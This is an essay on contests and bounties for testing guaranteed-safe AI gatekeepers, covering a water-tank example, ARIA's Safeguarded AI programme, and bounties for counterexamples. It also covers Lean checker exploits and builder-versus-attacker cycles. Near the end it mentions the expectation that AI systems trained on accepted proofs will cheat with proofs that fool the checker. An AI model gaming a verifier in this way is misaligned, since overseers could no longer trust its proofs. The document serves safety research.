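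A gatekeeper that guarantees safety will refuse some safe requests. Xia's own gate checked requests against independent meters and stopped most of the errors, but it also refused 22% of safe requests. All of those refused requests would have brought the voltage within 1% of its limit. The test deliberately used requests near the limit, so the refusal rate would probably be much lower in ordinary operation. An organiser should publish the rates of both unsafe approvals and unnecessary refusals, since a ranking by cost alone could hide the fact that a gatekeeper was safe only because the controller happened to behave well.

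### What failure-free runs can show

An organiser may want to check the proof by running each entry many times. As with random tests of a specification, 300 independent runs without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, n such runs give a bound of about 3/n, because an entry with a failure rate of 3/n has about a 5% chance, (1 − 3/n)ⁿ, of passing them all. A bound of one in a million takes about three million runs.

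The same arithmetic applies to road tests. Dalrymple and colleagues write that after a million miles without an intervention, a car's failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But a car with exactly that rate would have a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure. After such a test, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about three per million miles.

The runs must be independent. If 300 runs reuse the same ten days of weather, they provide an amount of evidence much closer to that of ten independent runs than of 300. The runs must also be new, because an entrant who fixes each failure and tries again until all 300 runs are clean has shown very little. With many entrants, some could pass by luck. If 100 teams each had a true failure rate of 1% per run, about five would complete 300 runs without a failure.

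Even a perfect test of this kind applies only to the simulator. Three million runs will not reveal that real customers can draw 2.5 if simulated customers never draw more than 2. Testing can also change the conditions it measures. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that people might drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to having them on the road.

A certificate already covers every run in the model, so repeating runs under the same assumptions mostly tests whether the entrant programmed the gatekeeper correctly. The organiser would learn more by changing the simulator.

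### Hidden changes and held-out models

If entrants can read the simulator's code, they can copy it into their world model, and their proof will then fit the simulator perfectly. To find out whether the model would survive contact with anything else, the organiser needs changes that entrants don't know about. For the tank, they could include these:

| Hidden change | Does the entrant's model cover it? | What a good entry does |
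|---|---|---|
| A new daily pattern, with demand never above 2 | Yes | Keeps the level within its limits |
| Demand up to 2.5 | No | Notices the first excess and adjusts before the tank runs dry |
| A sensor that always reads 0.5 too high | Only if the model includes sensor error | Keeps a safety margin or compares a second sensor |
| Demand that stays at 3.5 | No | Warns the operator early |

A failure under the new daily pattern would disprove the guarantee or expose a fault in the software, so it should disqualify the entry. Disqualifying entries that fail under the other changes would be unfair, because no entrant can prove safety under every possible fault. Those changes would be better used in a separate test of monitoring and fallback, with points for reacting quickly and correctly.

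A small reserve makes such a reaction possible. Suppose the gatekeeper plans for a level of at least 0.5 instead of 0. The first time customers draw 2.5, the tank still has enough water. The monitor can calculate the demand from the inflow and the change in level, detect that it exceeded 2, and switch to a rule that allows for 2.5. The reserve takes up 5% of the tank's capacity. It would also keep the tank from running dry if the sensor read 0.5 too high, as long as demand stayed within 2. But the monitor would not detect that fault, because a constant error cancels out when it subtracts one reading from another.

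The organiser can also test the world model without waiting for an accident, by running several held-out simulators, preferably written by different people, and checking whether each entrant's model allows what happened in them. A single recorded demand of 2.3 refutes the claim that demand never goes above 2, even if the tank was half full at the time. Recordings from a real plant would work the same way and would add realism with little extra effort.

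An entrant could try to pass this test with a model so broad that it allows everything, but then no certificate for the tank would exist. If demand can be anywhere from 0 to 10, one large draw can leave the tank nearly empty, and the pump can't refill it fast enough. The certificate requirement therefore penalises models that are too broad, which complements the held-out data test's penalty for models that are too narrow.

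### A final round on hardware

Finalists could then run their gatekeepers on a real tank, a laboratory copy of a small grid, or a vehicle on a closed track. Real equipment has delays, worn valves and noisy sensors that a simulator's author may have left out. The hardware round is meant to find false assumptions, and a few varied days of operation could be enough for that. It can't establish a low failure rate, since 30 clean runs would only show that the rate is below about 10%.

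Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody can safely switch off the controller of a car in motion, so the fallback controller has to be able to bring the car to a safe state. The organiser should therefore test the fallback by interrupting the main controller at difficult moments, such as when the tank is nearly empty and demand is high.

Attackers make the physical assumptions even less reliable. In Omohundro's example, an engineer's model of how a steel beam bends is accurate for normal beams, but someone who interferes with the manufacturing can make a beam that doesn't bend as the model predicts. Omohundro proposes including such weaknesses in the formal model. That seems right in principle, but each layer of detail adds more assumptions, so the organiser has to say in advance which parts of the equipment an attacker may touch.

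### Evidence from simulated contests

The best-known contest of this kind is Learning to Run a Power Network, a yearly series from 2019 to 2023. AI agents had to keep a simulated grid running by reconnecting lines and substations as supply and demand changed. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) reports that the winning methods varied. The 2022 winner planned ahead with a tree search like the one in the game-playing program AlphaZero, while the leading entries of 2023 used reinforcement learning without such a search. Systems with hand-written expert rules also reached the top three several times.

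Zetto and colleagues compared several methods on the grid from the first contest, which has 14 substations, 20 lines and 5 generators. Each scenario lasts up to 8,064 steps, and the score is the average share of those steps that the grid survives.

| Agent | Average share survived |
|---|---|
| DQN, a basic learning method | 1.1% |
| Does nothing | 10.5% |
| PPO, a standard learning method, changing connections | 40.3% |
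| Improved PPO with hand-written rules | 91.8% |
| Tree search, original reward | 92.8% |
| Tree search, rewarded only for survival | 98.4% |

The top result, an average of 98.4%, is impressive but is not a guarantee. It could mean that about 3% of scenarios ended in a blackout halfway through. It also averages the best moment of each training run, which slightly inflates it. The test set had about 100 scenarios, so even a perfect score would have bounded the failure rate only at about 3%.

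When an agent does nothing, the grid fails after a tenth of the time on average, so the obvious fallback is unsafe. The basic learning method did even worse, so a controller shouldn't be trusted just because it has been trained. Entrants in a gatekeeper contest on this grid would first have to find a fallback they could verify, which may be the hardest part. Some scenarios may be impossible to survive, so the organiser should also accept a proof that a scenario is impossible.

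Many of the agents already have something like an informal gatekeeper. They leave the grid alone until a line is close to its limit, and the early agents simulated their most promising actions before choosing one. But they lack a proof that covers every demand the model allows. The grid has 203 distinct actions, so a gatekeeper could check each one, but there are 41,209 sequences of two actions and more than eight million of three. Real transmission networks are larger, with thousands of nodes.

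In Zetto and colleagues' experiments, agents with a simple survival reward lasted much longer than agents with a reward that combined several goals, which survived only about 56% of the steps. This is some evidence for scoring safety separately from efficiency in a contest, although it concerns how agents learn rather than how judges should rank them.

Other projects come closer to proof, but on much smaller systems. The open-source benchmark safe-control-gym simulates a small drone and a pole balanced on a cart, and lets researchers add safety limits and disturbances. ARCH-COMP, a friendly yearly competition between verification tools, has a category for systems with neural-network controllers, in which the tools try to compute a set that contains every state the system can reach. The problems in this category have mostly had a dozen variables or fewer. A new challenge would have to require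 proofs like those in ARCH-COMP for systems at least as large as the 14-substation grid.

In its 2024 call for application projects, ARIA asked for problems that come in a series of sizes, from simple to complex. A sponsor could likewise start with the tank, continue with a grid of a few substations, and offer the main prize for a system larger than anyone can yet verify.

### Why ARIA turned to cybersecurity

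ARIA came closer than any other funder to paying for this format. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began with a thesis that David Dalrymple published in February 2024. The plan was for AI systems to help experts write a world model and a specification, search for proofs, and train a controller that the proofs could cover. A backup controller with stronger guarantees would take over whenever verification of the main one failed. ARIA wanted to demonstrate this in simulation and then in at least one real application worth billions of pounds.

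A convincing demonstration was also meant to serve a political purpose, by persuading rival developers that the necessary research would take less than 15 years and would meanwhile yield more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI. According to the thesis, rivals who believed this might agree to use the most powerful AI only behind such safeguards.

In August 2024 ARIA offered £5.4 million to about ten teams of developers for a first round of application projects. Each team was to write a series of test problems, find data or simulators, and work out how to compare a new controller with existing practice. A second round of about £8 million would have paid two to four teams to build a working product. ARIA left verified software out of the call because the AI community already considered it possible and valuable.

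The projects covered different fields. The University of Oxford (2025) describes one on coordinating devices at the edge of the electricity grid and another on verifying AI systems that run business processes. In a project on drug supply chains, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of their processes and identified the most promising applications. ARIA reports that the team is now working with companies to build and test products. These projects are useful groundwork, but none appears to have reported a verified gatekeeper in operation.

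In November 2025, ARIA dropped its plan to give £18 million to one non-profit organisation to develop the machine-learning parts of the gatekeeper. According to the ARIA call, the work would have run from early 2026 to the end of 2027. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every new frontier model of the past year had been more capable than expected. Dalrymple thought that general-purpose models would probably soon have many of the abilities the grant was meant to develop, and that ARIA would more likely than not select no applicant. When ARIA's chief technology officer asked whether they could just stop, Dalrymple and the chief executive quickly agreed.

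ARIA moved the £18 million to its verification toolkit. It also dropped the second round of physical applications, though it let the existing projects run to their planned end, and made cybersecurity its main application. It has given several reasons:

- Feedback is much faster in information technology than in physical industries, and Dalrymple expects AI to change society sooner than the original plan assumed.
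- Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use internet connections where they once had dedicated wires, and AI gives more people the ability to attack them.
- The original plan relied on the possibility that developers would not make dangerous AI openly available. ARIA now considers that hypothesis false.
- International agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely to arrive in time, so ARIA wants to make society more resilient instead.

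ARIA stopped before the round that would have built gatekeepers for physical systems, so the central claim of the 2024 thesis remains untested. None of its reasons for stopping was a finding that such gatekeepers fail. The decision reverses ARIA's earlier view that verified software didn't need its help. That seems sensible given how quickly AI has improved at both writing proofs and attacking software, but it leaves the physical format without its most obvious funder.

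ARIA may return to this format. Its May 2026 thesis still lists energy, transport and medical devices as later goals, and mentions a possible further call for applications in 2027. As of December 2026, ARIA's open call covers only security-critical software. Another sponsor could try to build on the test problems from the first projects, but would need the teams' permission, because the teams own their work and the licence ARIA requested covers data only for research within its own programme.

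### Whether anyone can model a biology laboratory

The tank and the grid have well-understood physics and measurable limits. Critics of guaranteed-safe AI doubt that the method can extend far beyond such systems, and Hatfield-Dodds's exercise of specifying a safe biology laboratory shows why. The laboratory's world model would have to predict what new biological material does in a living body, and what the staff or an intruder might do with it. The specification would have to separate dangerous work from valuable research that may look very similar.

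Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the claim that the world is too complex to model. One is that a model can include its own uncertainty, such as the range of pedestrian behaviours in the self-driving example. This reply works well for self-driving because a pedestrian's speed has a known limit. In a laboratory, a range that covered every plausible outcome of a new experiment could be so wide that the gatekeeper would reject almost everything new. Similarly, no certificate exists for a tank whose customers may draw any amount up to 10.

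Another reply is that the most worrying AI systems are supposed to be able to carry out complicated plans reliably. If they can predict the world well enough to do that, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. This argument has some force, but experts may be unable to audit an accurate model inside a neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate. A safety proof also has to cover every route to harm, not just the one an attacker would need to predict.

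The remaining reply is that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world. That is correct, but it doesn't solve the problem for a contest. The judges would have to decide whether to award the prize for a guarantee, and a method can fail to support one even if it is no worse than its rivals.

A more practical response is to narrow the guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest conservative specifications, which are sufficient for safety but also forbid some harmless actions. For example, a laboratory robot could be limited to a list of approved procedures. The world model would then only have to cover the robot, but the robot couldn't do valuable new work, which is what Hatfield-Dodds wanted to avoid. Guarantees can also cover less time. A system could be allowed to run for one hour and then switch to a safe mode unless it passed a new verification. That limits how far an error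 can grow, though it doesn't help if the model has the same error every hour.

ARIA's criteria for its application projects support the critics on this point. The criteria exclude fields where the main difficulty is an unsolved scientific problem or something nobody can measure in enough detail. An open-ended biology laboratory has both difficulties. Hatfield-Dodds therefore seems to be right about the laboratory as a whole, while the replies work better for individual machines inside it, such as a freezer, a ventilation system or a door that has to stay locked.

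Even a single mechanical device may be hard to guarantee. Hatfield-Dodds has bet $10,000 against $1,000 that by the end of 2026 nobody will have designed a mechanical lock, proved that it cannot be picked, and made at least three working copies.

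## Bounties for counterexamples to claimed guarantees

Goldhaber and Omohundro's unpickable lock would be easy to test in public, because picking it once would refute the claim. A bounty applies the same test to any guarantee. The sponsor publishes an existing claim and its assumptions, then pays whoever shows that the claim fails, so entrants don't have to build anything.

For the water tank, the claim could be that the level stays between 0 and 10 whatever the AI controller proposes, as long as demand stays between 0 and 2 and the level sensor is exact. The sponsor would publish the proof and the gatekeeper's code and keep the reward open for a year or more. An entrant would submit a starting level and a sequence of demands and proposed inflows. The judge would run these through the same version of the software and see whether the tank overflows. Anyone else could repeat the test, so nobody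 would have to trust the entrant.

If the system behaves randomly, the entrant should also submit the random seeds, or a method that works in a stated share of runs. For a physical device, the judge needs a second copy, because the attack may have damaged the first. The rules should name a judge who didn't help make the claim, and set a deadline for the ruling.

### What different counterexamples should pay

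An entrant can show that the proved statement is false, that one of its assumptions is false, or that the system does harm while meeting its specification. These deserve different payments:

| What the entrant shows | Example from the tank | Suggested payment |
|---|---|---|
| The proved statement fails | The tank overflows although demand stayed between 0 and 2 | The full reward |
| An assumption fails | Customers draw 2.5 and the tank runs dry | Up to the full reward, depending on how easily it could happen |
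| Harm within the specification | The gatekeeper switches the pump so often that it burns out | An amount set by a panel, using a published list of harms |

If the proved statement fails, the fault must lie in the proof checker, the compiler or some other tool, and other people's proofs may be affected too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture that Lean's kernel accepted. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour, according to their postmortem, as quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Lean (2026) acknowledges that the exploit worked even with comparator, the recommended judging tool. The independent checker nanoda did not have the same bug, so Kumar had to exploit a separate one to get the proof past it too.

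Some checker bugs are less serious. A week earlier, Lean (2026) had fixed one that Patrick Hulin found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. It could be exploited only if malicious code ran in the same process as the kernel, which comparator prevents. A sponsor should pay much more for a bug that gets past the official judging procedure. It could also pay for checker bugs from a separate fund, since they may reveal nothing about the system whose guarantee is being tested.

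Failed assumptions are harder to price because some are serious, like the overflow in Lean's runtime that crashed lean-zip, and others are trivial, like the fact that any tank floods if somebody cuts it open. The sponsor should therefore publish one list of assumptions it wants people to attack and another of those it concedes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds preferred threat modelling, a direct study of what could go wrong, to proofs that rely on a world model. A bounty on assumptions would pay outsiders to do that kind of study.

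Wi-Fi is a well-known example of a system that was attacked without violating its proved properties. Researchers had proved that the handshake in the WPA2 security standard kept its key secret. Vanhoef and Piessens (2017), in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, then tricked devices into reinstalling a key already in use, which reset a counter whose values must never repeat and let an attacker decrypt messages. The proved properties still held, because the proof did not cover when a device installs the key. A bounty that paid only for violations of the theorem would not have rewarded this attack.

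Ordinary security contests already pay more for more harmful flaws. Sherlock's *The Ethereum Fusaka Audit Contest*, for an upgrade to the Ethereum blockchain, set the total pot at $50,000 for a valid finding of low severity, $200,000 for medium, $500,000 for high and $2 million for critical. The sponsor kept most of its money unless somebody found a serious flaw. A guarantee bounty could use a similar scale, but severity should count separately from the kind of counterexample, because even a harmless violation of a theorem is important evidence about the proof method.

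### Where researchers have found faults in verified software

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), which Amaral and colleagues cite, is a good guide to what a bounty would turn up. It found 16 bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, none of them in the verified protocols themselves. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects each system to the network and the operating system, three were in specifications, and two were in verification tools.

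Compilers show a similar pattern. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports more than 325 previously unknown bugs, found by compiling random C programs with different compilers and comparing the results. They included 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, both widely used compilers. CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked correctness proof, had errors in the parts that the proof did not cover. Two other faults came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a 16-bit limit on a number inside an instruction. After repairs, about six years of processor time spent on testing found no program that the development version of CompCert silently compiled incorrectly.

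These results are good news for verification, but they mean a bounty for violations of the theorem alone would almost never pay out. A long period without a winner would be weak evidence that the whole system is safe. Most of the reward money should go to examples of failed assumptions and of harm that occurs while the system meets its specification.

### When an attack is worth trying

Let p be the attacker's chance of success, R the reward and c the cost of the attempt. An attacker who cares only about money tries if

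pR > c.

If two weeks of expert work cost $10,000 and have a 2% chance of success, the reward has to exceed $500,000 for the attempt to be profitable on average. If an AI agent has the same chance for $100, a reward of just over $5,000 is enough. Small bounties are therefore workable if cheap agents are good at finding flaws.

The attacker also has to consider rivals. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a flaw exists, and each attacker would independently find it with probability 50%. If n equally fast attackers start together and only the first valid report earns money, each expects to win

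0.3 × R × (1 − 0.5ⁿ) ÷ n.

With a $100,000 reward, a lone attacker expects to earn $15,000, each of five attackers about $5,800, and each of six about $4,900. If an attempt costs $5,000, a sixth attacker would stay away. Doubling the reward would attract up to eleven attackers, but the chance of finding an existing flaw would rise only from 97% to over 99.9%. The sponsor would probably do more good by using the extra money to attract people with different skills.

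### What silence is worth

With the same numbers, the probability that a flaw exists after k independent failures is

0.3 × 0.5ᵏ ÷ (0.3 × 0.5ᵏ + 0.7).

After three attackers fail, the probability that the guarantee has a flaw is 0.0375 ÷ 0.7375, or about 5%. This result depends on the starting guess of 30%, which nobody can measure precisely, and on the assumption that each attacker would find half of all flaws.

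It also depends on the attempts being independent, and repeated runs of one AI model are not, because they share the same training and gaps in knowledge. If one run misses an obscure hardware fault because of such a gap, the hundredth run probably will too. Runs can also share tendencies such as stopping early, which is why the blogger who attacked lean-zip hid the theorems from the agent.

Suppose the model finds half of all possible flaws 90% of the time and the other half only 10% of the time. A single run still finds a random flaw with probability 50%, but repeated failures are now much weaker evidence:

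| Failed attempts | Chance of a flaw, independent attackers | Chance of a flaw, one model run repeatedly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 18% | 18% |
| 3 | 5% | 14% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 7% |

Ten failed attempts by one AI model to break a guarantee are weaker evidence for it than three by independent attackers, because the model's failures mostly rule out the flaws it is good at finding. Using different models should help, though they may share training data and so miss the same flaws. A sponsor should look for a mix of models, conventional testing tools, and people who know the hardware or the industry.

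A lack of reports is poor evidence for a guarantee if nobody tried to break it. Suppose each of three people has a one-in-three chance of attempting an attack, and an attacker has a one-in-two chance of finding an existing flaw. Each person then misses the flaw with probability 5/6, so receiving no reports from the three lowers the estimated chance of a flaw only from 30% to about 20%. The sponsor can't tell this case from one in which all three made serious attempts and failed. The sponsor could therefore pay a small fee for each documented failed attempt, with a list of the methods used, and publish the number of attempts.

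Published failures also discourage the next attacker. An attempt is worth 15% of the reward at the start but about 2.5% after three independent failures, so the reward would have to be about six times as large to be equally attractive. But if the reward rises on a schedule, an attacker who has already found a flaw may wait for a larger reward. Sherlock's terms do the opposite, multiplying the value of findings by 2 in the first week and by 1.5 in the second. A reasonable compromise would be to raise the reward in small steps, so the risk that a rival reports the flaw first outweighs the gain from waiting.

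### Two earlier contests

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest on the apparently simple task of telling birds from bicycles. Defenders would submit image classifiers, which could decline to answer on difficult pictures. Attackers could submit any picture that was clearly a bird or a bicycle, and a single confident mistake would break the classifier. Earlier research had mostly limited attackers to tiny changes in an existing picture, so allowing any clear picture was much closer to what a real attacker could do.

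Human judges had to agree on what each picture showed. The organisers began with a warm-up round of fixed attacks and planned to open the prize round once defenders could withstand them. The prize round does not appear to have taken place. A standing bounty needs a claim strong enough to be worth attacking, and in 2018 nobody seems to have had one, even for the simple task of distinguishing pictures of birds from pictures of bicycles.

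DARPA's hardware bounty, Finding Exploits to Thwart Tampering (FETT), produced results. It ran from July to October 2020 with the security company Synack and tested experimental processors designed to block whole classes of software attack. The demonstration systems, which included a medical database and a voter registration system, deliberately ran software with known flaws, so attackers had to defeat the hardware's protections.

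According to DARPA's summary from January 2021, more than 580 researchers spent over 13,000 hours and found ten valid vulnerabilities, seven critical and three of high severity. That is about 1,300 hours per vulnerability. Most of the critical ones came from interactions between the hardware, firmware and operating system. The processors did not come with the kind of guarantee discussed here, but the recorded hours make the result much more informative than an absence of reports would have been. A sponsor of a guarantee bounty should record effort in the same way.

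### The unpickable lock

Goldhaber and Omohundro proposed designing an unpickable lock in *Provably Safe AI* as a project that combines security with mechanical engineering. Researchers would simulate locks and ways to pick them, verify human designs, and have AI create designs that provably cannot be picked mechanically. Hatfield-Dodds called the project "a beautifully compact crux" for the whole approach and offered in 2024 to bet against it.

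Omohundro declined to bet, but one of Dalrymple's co-authors accepted and put up the $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000. If the verified lock and its three copies exist by the end of 2026, the proposed terms give experts until the end of 2027 to pick it. Hatfield-Dodds wins if an attempt succeeds, and the co-author wins if credible attempts fail. If nobody makes a credible attempt, each side gives half its stake to charity.

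The other terms would also suit a bounty. The attackers see the design beforehand, because surviving an attack proves little if the lock relies on a secret design. The design must allow at least a thousand different keys. Hatfield-Dodds wanted three copies of the lock partly because an attacker might bend a part after a few hours, and then even the right key might not work.

However, the parties did not fully define "picking". One commenter asked whether a custom device that did something surprising but harmless to the mechanism would count, and suggested excluding a robot arm that takes the key from Hatfield-Dodds's pocket. Another replied that finding a good definition is a large part of the verification problem, so it would be better to let an arbiter decide later whether the chosen definition was adequate. That is fine for a friendly bet, but entrants to a bounty should not have to spend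 months on an attack before learning that it doesn't count.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have built such a lock or seriously tried to, so Hatfield-Dodds will almost certainly win the bet. At these odds, the co-author needed at least a 1 in 11 chance (about 9%) of winning to break even. The co-author later put the chance of success below 10% because no relevant project had started in the previous six months.

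That would support Hatfield-Dodds's prediction, but it would be weak evidence that the lock is impossible. None of the $11,000 was offered to lockmakers, and designing, proving and manufacturing a new lock would probably cost far more. A prize of a few hundred thousand dollars would be a much better test.

### A prize for a proof about an image classifier

Hatfield-Dodds had earlier offered $1,000 for proving how much a neural network's output probability for a handwritten digit could change between two images that differ only in the last bit of one pixel. The network had to use a standard design called EfficientNet and recognise at least 99% of the digits in a common test set. The proof could not include running the network, and the deadline was the start of 2023. Hatfield-Dodds also offered to bet that nobody would do this by 2025, or prove anything similar about a model of GPT-3's class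 by 2040.

One participant suggested a trick that makes the answer zero. The computer converts pixel values, which range from 0 to 255, to fractions between 0 and 1. The first layer would multiply these fractions by 2⁻¹⁴⁹, the smallest positive number that the usual 32-bit format can represent. Results less than half that size round to zero and the rest round up, so pixel values up to 127 become 0 and values of 128 or more become 2⁻¹⁴⁹. The next step would scale 2⁻¹⁴⁹ back up to exactly 1.

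The network would then receive only black and white pixels. Flipping the last bit of a pixel can turn 126 into 127, or 128 into 129, but never 127 into 128, so the network's input would not change, and neither would its output. Digits are easy enough to recognise in black and white that accuracy would probably stay above 99%.

Hatfield-Dodds was willing to pay if the trick worked, but objected that it was unlike any safety proof that matters. Nobody appears to have submitted the finished network. The proposal shows how hard prize rules are to write, because it followed them while avoiding the difficulty they were meant to test. The argument depends on how computers round small numbers. When another participant suggested bounding the network with ordinary calculus, Hatfield-Dodds insisted that the proof cover the actual floating-point arithmetic.

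Despite these doubts about proof, Hatfield-Dodds hoped that automatic counterexamples might push machine learning towards systems with clear, testable properties.

### Paying for a proof or a disproof

The Ethereum Foundation's Proximity Prize offers $1 million for proving or disproving a set of conjectures about the security of SNARKs, which are short proofs that a long computation was done correctly. The prover encodes the data as the values of a polynomial at a set of points, which is called Reed–Solomon encoding. The verifier reads the values at a few random points to test whether the whole list is close to a valid encoding.

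If the polynomial has k coefficients, the rate of the code is ρ = k/n. Let δ be the share of points at which a list must differ from every valid encoding before the test has to reject it. A random point exposes such a list with probability at least δ, so in a simplified test t random points miss it with probability at most

(1 − δ)ᵗ.

A common target is 2⁻¹²⁸, or "128 bits" of security. For ρ = 1/2, mathematicians can prove that δ is safe up to about 1 − √ρ, or 0.29, which requires 256 points. The conjectures would allow nearly 1 − ρ, or 0.5, which would require only about 128 points. Many projects had assumed that the larger value was safe.

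Mohnblatt's *Proximity Gaps* (2025) reports that six papers on the proximity gaps conjecture appeared within a week in November 2025, and that three of them disproved part of it. One of them, Crites and Stewart's *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (2025), refuted several versions that extended up to the theoretical limit. Kambiré's *Proximity Gaps Conjecture Fails Near Capacity over Prime Fields* (2026) gave a detailed proof that the conjecture fails slightly below the limit for another family of codes.

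These results were useful to people who run SNARKs. Mohnblatt estimates that returning to fully proven settings would double proof size and roughly double verification time. Moving to the nearest unrefuted settings would add only 2–3%. A prize that paid only for a proof would not have rewarded researchers for this information and might have tempted them to keep a refutation private.

The answer so far is partial, since a large range of settings is still unresolved. *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) sets out the remaining grand challenges. Boneh and Fenzi also judge the prize. Later work includes *Algorithmic List Decoding at Capacity and Optimal Proximity Gaps for Reed-Solomon Codes* (2026), which cites the prize. The Foundation does not appear to have announced a winner. Other sponsors should decide in advance what a partial answer earns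 and how to divide the money when several teams publish in the same week.

The Ethereum Foundation's better.codes challenge handles partial answers more neatly. *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (Ethereum Foundation, 2026) announced it in August. Entrants use their own AI agents to prove a higher security level, in bits, for one specific code, with a target of 128 bits. The theorem and settings are fixed, and comparator and Lean's kernel check each entry. The project publishes each accepted improvement, credits the entrant and the AI model, and shares new lemmas and impossibility results so others can avoid dead ends.

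A guarantee bounty could use the same kind of score. For a tank with random demand, entrants could compete to prove a lower bound on the probability of staying safe, while attackers try to show that the true probability is below some limit. The public could see how much is still unknown from the gap between the two numbers.

The Foundation can adjust the terms for awards and payments as the challenge progresses, which may discourage people from committing months of work. The launch came only three weeks after Lean fixed a bug that got past comparator, so running a second checker as well would be sensible.

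### Judging when reports are cheap

AI can now produce reports much faster than people can read them. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, and Xena notes that only around 45% came with Lean code. Three papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error. Bug bounties have a similar problem. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bounty in January 2026 after a flood of poor reports, many written with AI.

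The best defence against invalid reports is to accept only evidence that a computer can replay. Each submission would include the exact input, the software version and the expected violation. The judge's computer would run it in a sandbox and reject it without human review if the violation did not occur. This works well for violations of a theorem. If a report claims that a system caused harm while meeting its specification, replay can confirm the events, but people still have to decide whether the outcome was harmful.

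Replay can't tell the judge whether an assumption failed in realistic conditions, so some reports will always need a human. A refundable deposit can reduce their number. If the reward is R, the deposit is D and a report costs almost nothing to write, an entrant who expects to be right with probability q gains from submitting it only if

qR > (1 − q)D, or equivalently q > D ÷ (R + D).

With a reward of $10,000, a deposit of $100 deters reports with less than about a 1% chance of being right. Deterring reports with less than a 10% chance would require a deposit of about $1,100, which would exclude many students and independent researchers. The sponsor should therefore waive the deposit for people who have sent valid reports before, and return it after an honest mistake.

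AI can also sort the remaining reports by grouping duplicates and flagging missing evidence. According to *AI Agents & Ethereum Protocol Security* (Mathew, 2026), AI agents have already transformed how the Ethereum Foundation's protocol security team handles incoming reports. But an automatic system should not make the final decision to reject a report, because it may share a blind spot with the model that wrote the guarantee. A judge could read a random sample of rejected reports to estimate how many good ones the system wrongly rejects.

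A false report can also fool experts. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* announces a $256 bet on whether this will happen within a year. Max, one of its two authors, wins if somebody publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator, and experienced Lean programmers who discuss it need at least 48 hours to find the flaw. Both authors expect AI systems to cheat, and Max thinks training that rewards accepted proofs will eventually produce a cheat that people miss.

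Thomas, who works on Lean's tools, thinks experts will catch a trick in a proof because they can inspect the proof in many ways, and a trick that gets past one method rarely gets past them all. For example, if somebody converts the faulty definition from the false Collatz disproof back into ordinary source code, Lean rejects it before it reaches the kernel. Thomas worries more about small exploits inside enormous proofs. A sponsor could run these kinds of checks on every winning entry and hold the payment longer when the proof is very large.

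## Contests between teams that build and teams that attack

The sponsor of a bounty doesn't know who will attack a system or how hard they will try. A contest between builders and attackers, often called blue and red teams, removes much of that doubt. The sponsor engages the attackers in advance, lets them follow the design work, and sets a date for their report. Every system then faces an attack on a known schedule, so the findings can count towards the builders' scores. The attackers also know which properties the builders tried to prove and gave up on, so they can look for flaws there first.

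The main precedent is DARPA's HACMS programme. ARIA notes in its May 2026 cybersecurity call that vehicle control systems hardened with formal methods under HACMS withstood intense attack, including in a manned helicopter.

### ARIA's eight-week cycles

ARIA's call is the closest existing model for this format, although ARIA funds teams through grants and contracts instead of prizes. Several teams build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties, and one central team attacks all of it. An organisation may apply for both roles but can't hold both.

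Each cycle lasts eight weeks:

- For six weeks, the builders write and verify a system against a declared specification and threat model, which is a description of the attacker and what the attacker can do.
- For one week, the attackers try to break it. Their report lists what they tried, what happened, and how to reproduce any successful break.
- For one week, the builders study the report and agree on their next target with ARIA.

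The attackers can see all of the builders' work during the first six weeks, so they don't have to spend the attack week learning the system. ARIA expects them to look for gaps in the specification, doubtful assumptions in the trusted computing base, and mistakes in how the system connects to its environment. Researchers have found most of the faults in verified software in those places.

The programme ends in November 2027, so a team that started on time in September 2026 could complete at most eight cycles, and probably seven with breaks. According to SoTA Letters, ARIA chose short cycles so that the targets can become more ambitious as AI improves.

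The attacking team is paid under a service contract for delivering reports, not for the number of breaks it finds. The attackers therefore have no reason to exaggerate minor flaws, but also no financial reason to keep looking once they have enough for a respectable report. A contest could add a modest bonus for each serious break.

### How ARIA judges the builders

ARIA has no scoring formula but lists nine criteria, only one of which is performance under attack. The others include the importance of the target, the precision and completeness of the specification, the realism of the threat model, the strength of the machine-checked claim, and the chance that somebody will use the result. A system that survives every attack can still count as a failure if it protects nothing important.

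This works for a grant programme, where staff can use their judgement and change course every eight weeks. In a public contest, the losers would want to know how much each criterion counted, so the sponsor would have to publish weights or minimum standards beforehand.

Two of ARIA's other rules would transfer easily to a grand challenge. ARIA rejects projects whose claims are "vague, inflated, or poorly scoped". It also lets builders keep ownership of their software but requires them to publish all specifications and proofs, which lets outsiders see exactly what a team has claimed.

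The call covers only attacks that work by sending data to a system. It excludes attacks that trick staff, tamper with suppliers, or exploit badly configured systems or physical side channels. ARIA estimates that the covered attacks account for 30–40% of cyberattack costs, so even complete success would leave most of the damage untouched.

### From threat model to proof boundary

One of ARIA's six example targets is the part of an SSH server that faces the network. Administrators use SSH to log in to remote computers and control them, and nearly every server runs it.

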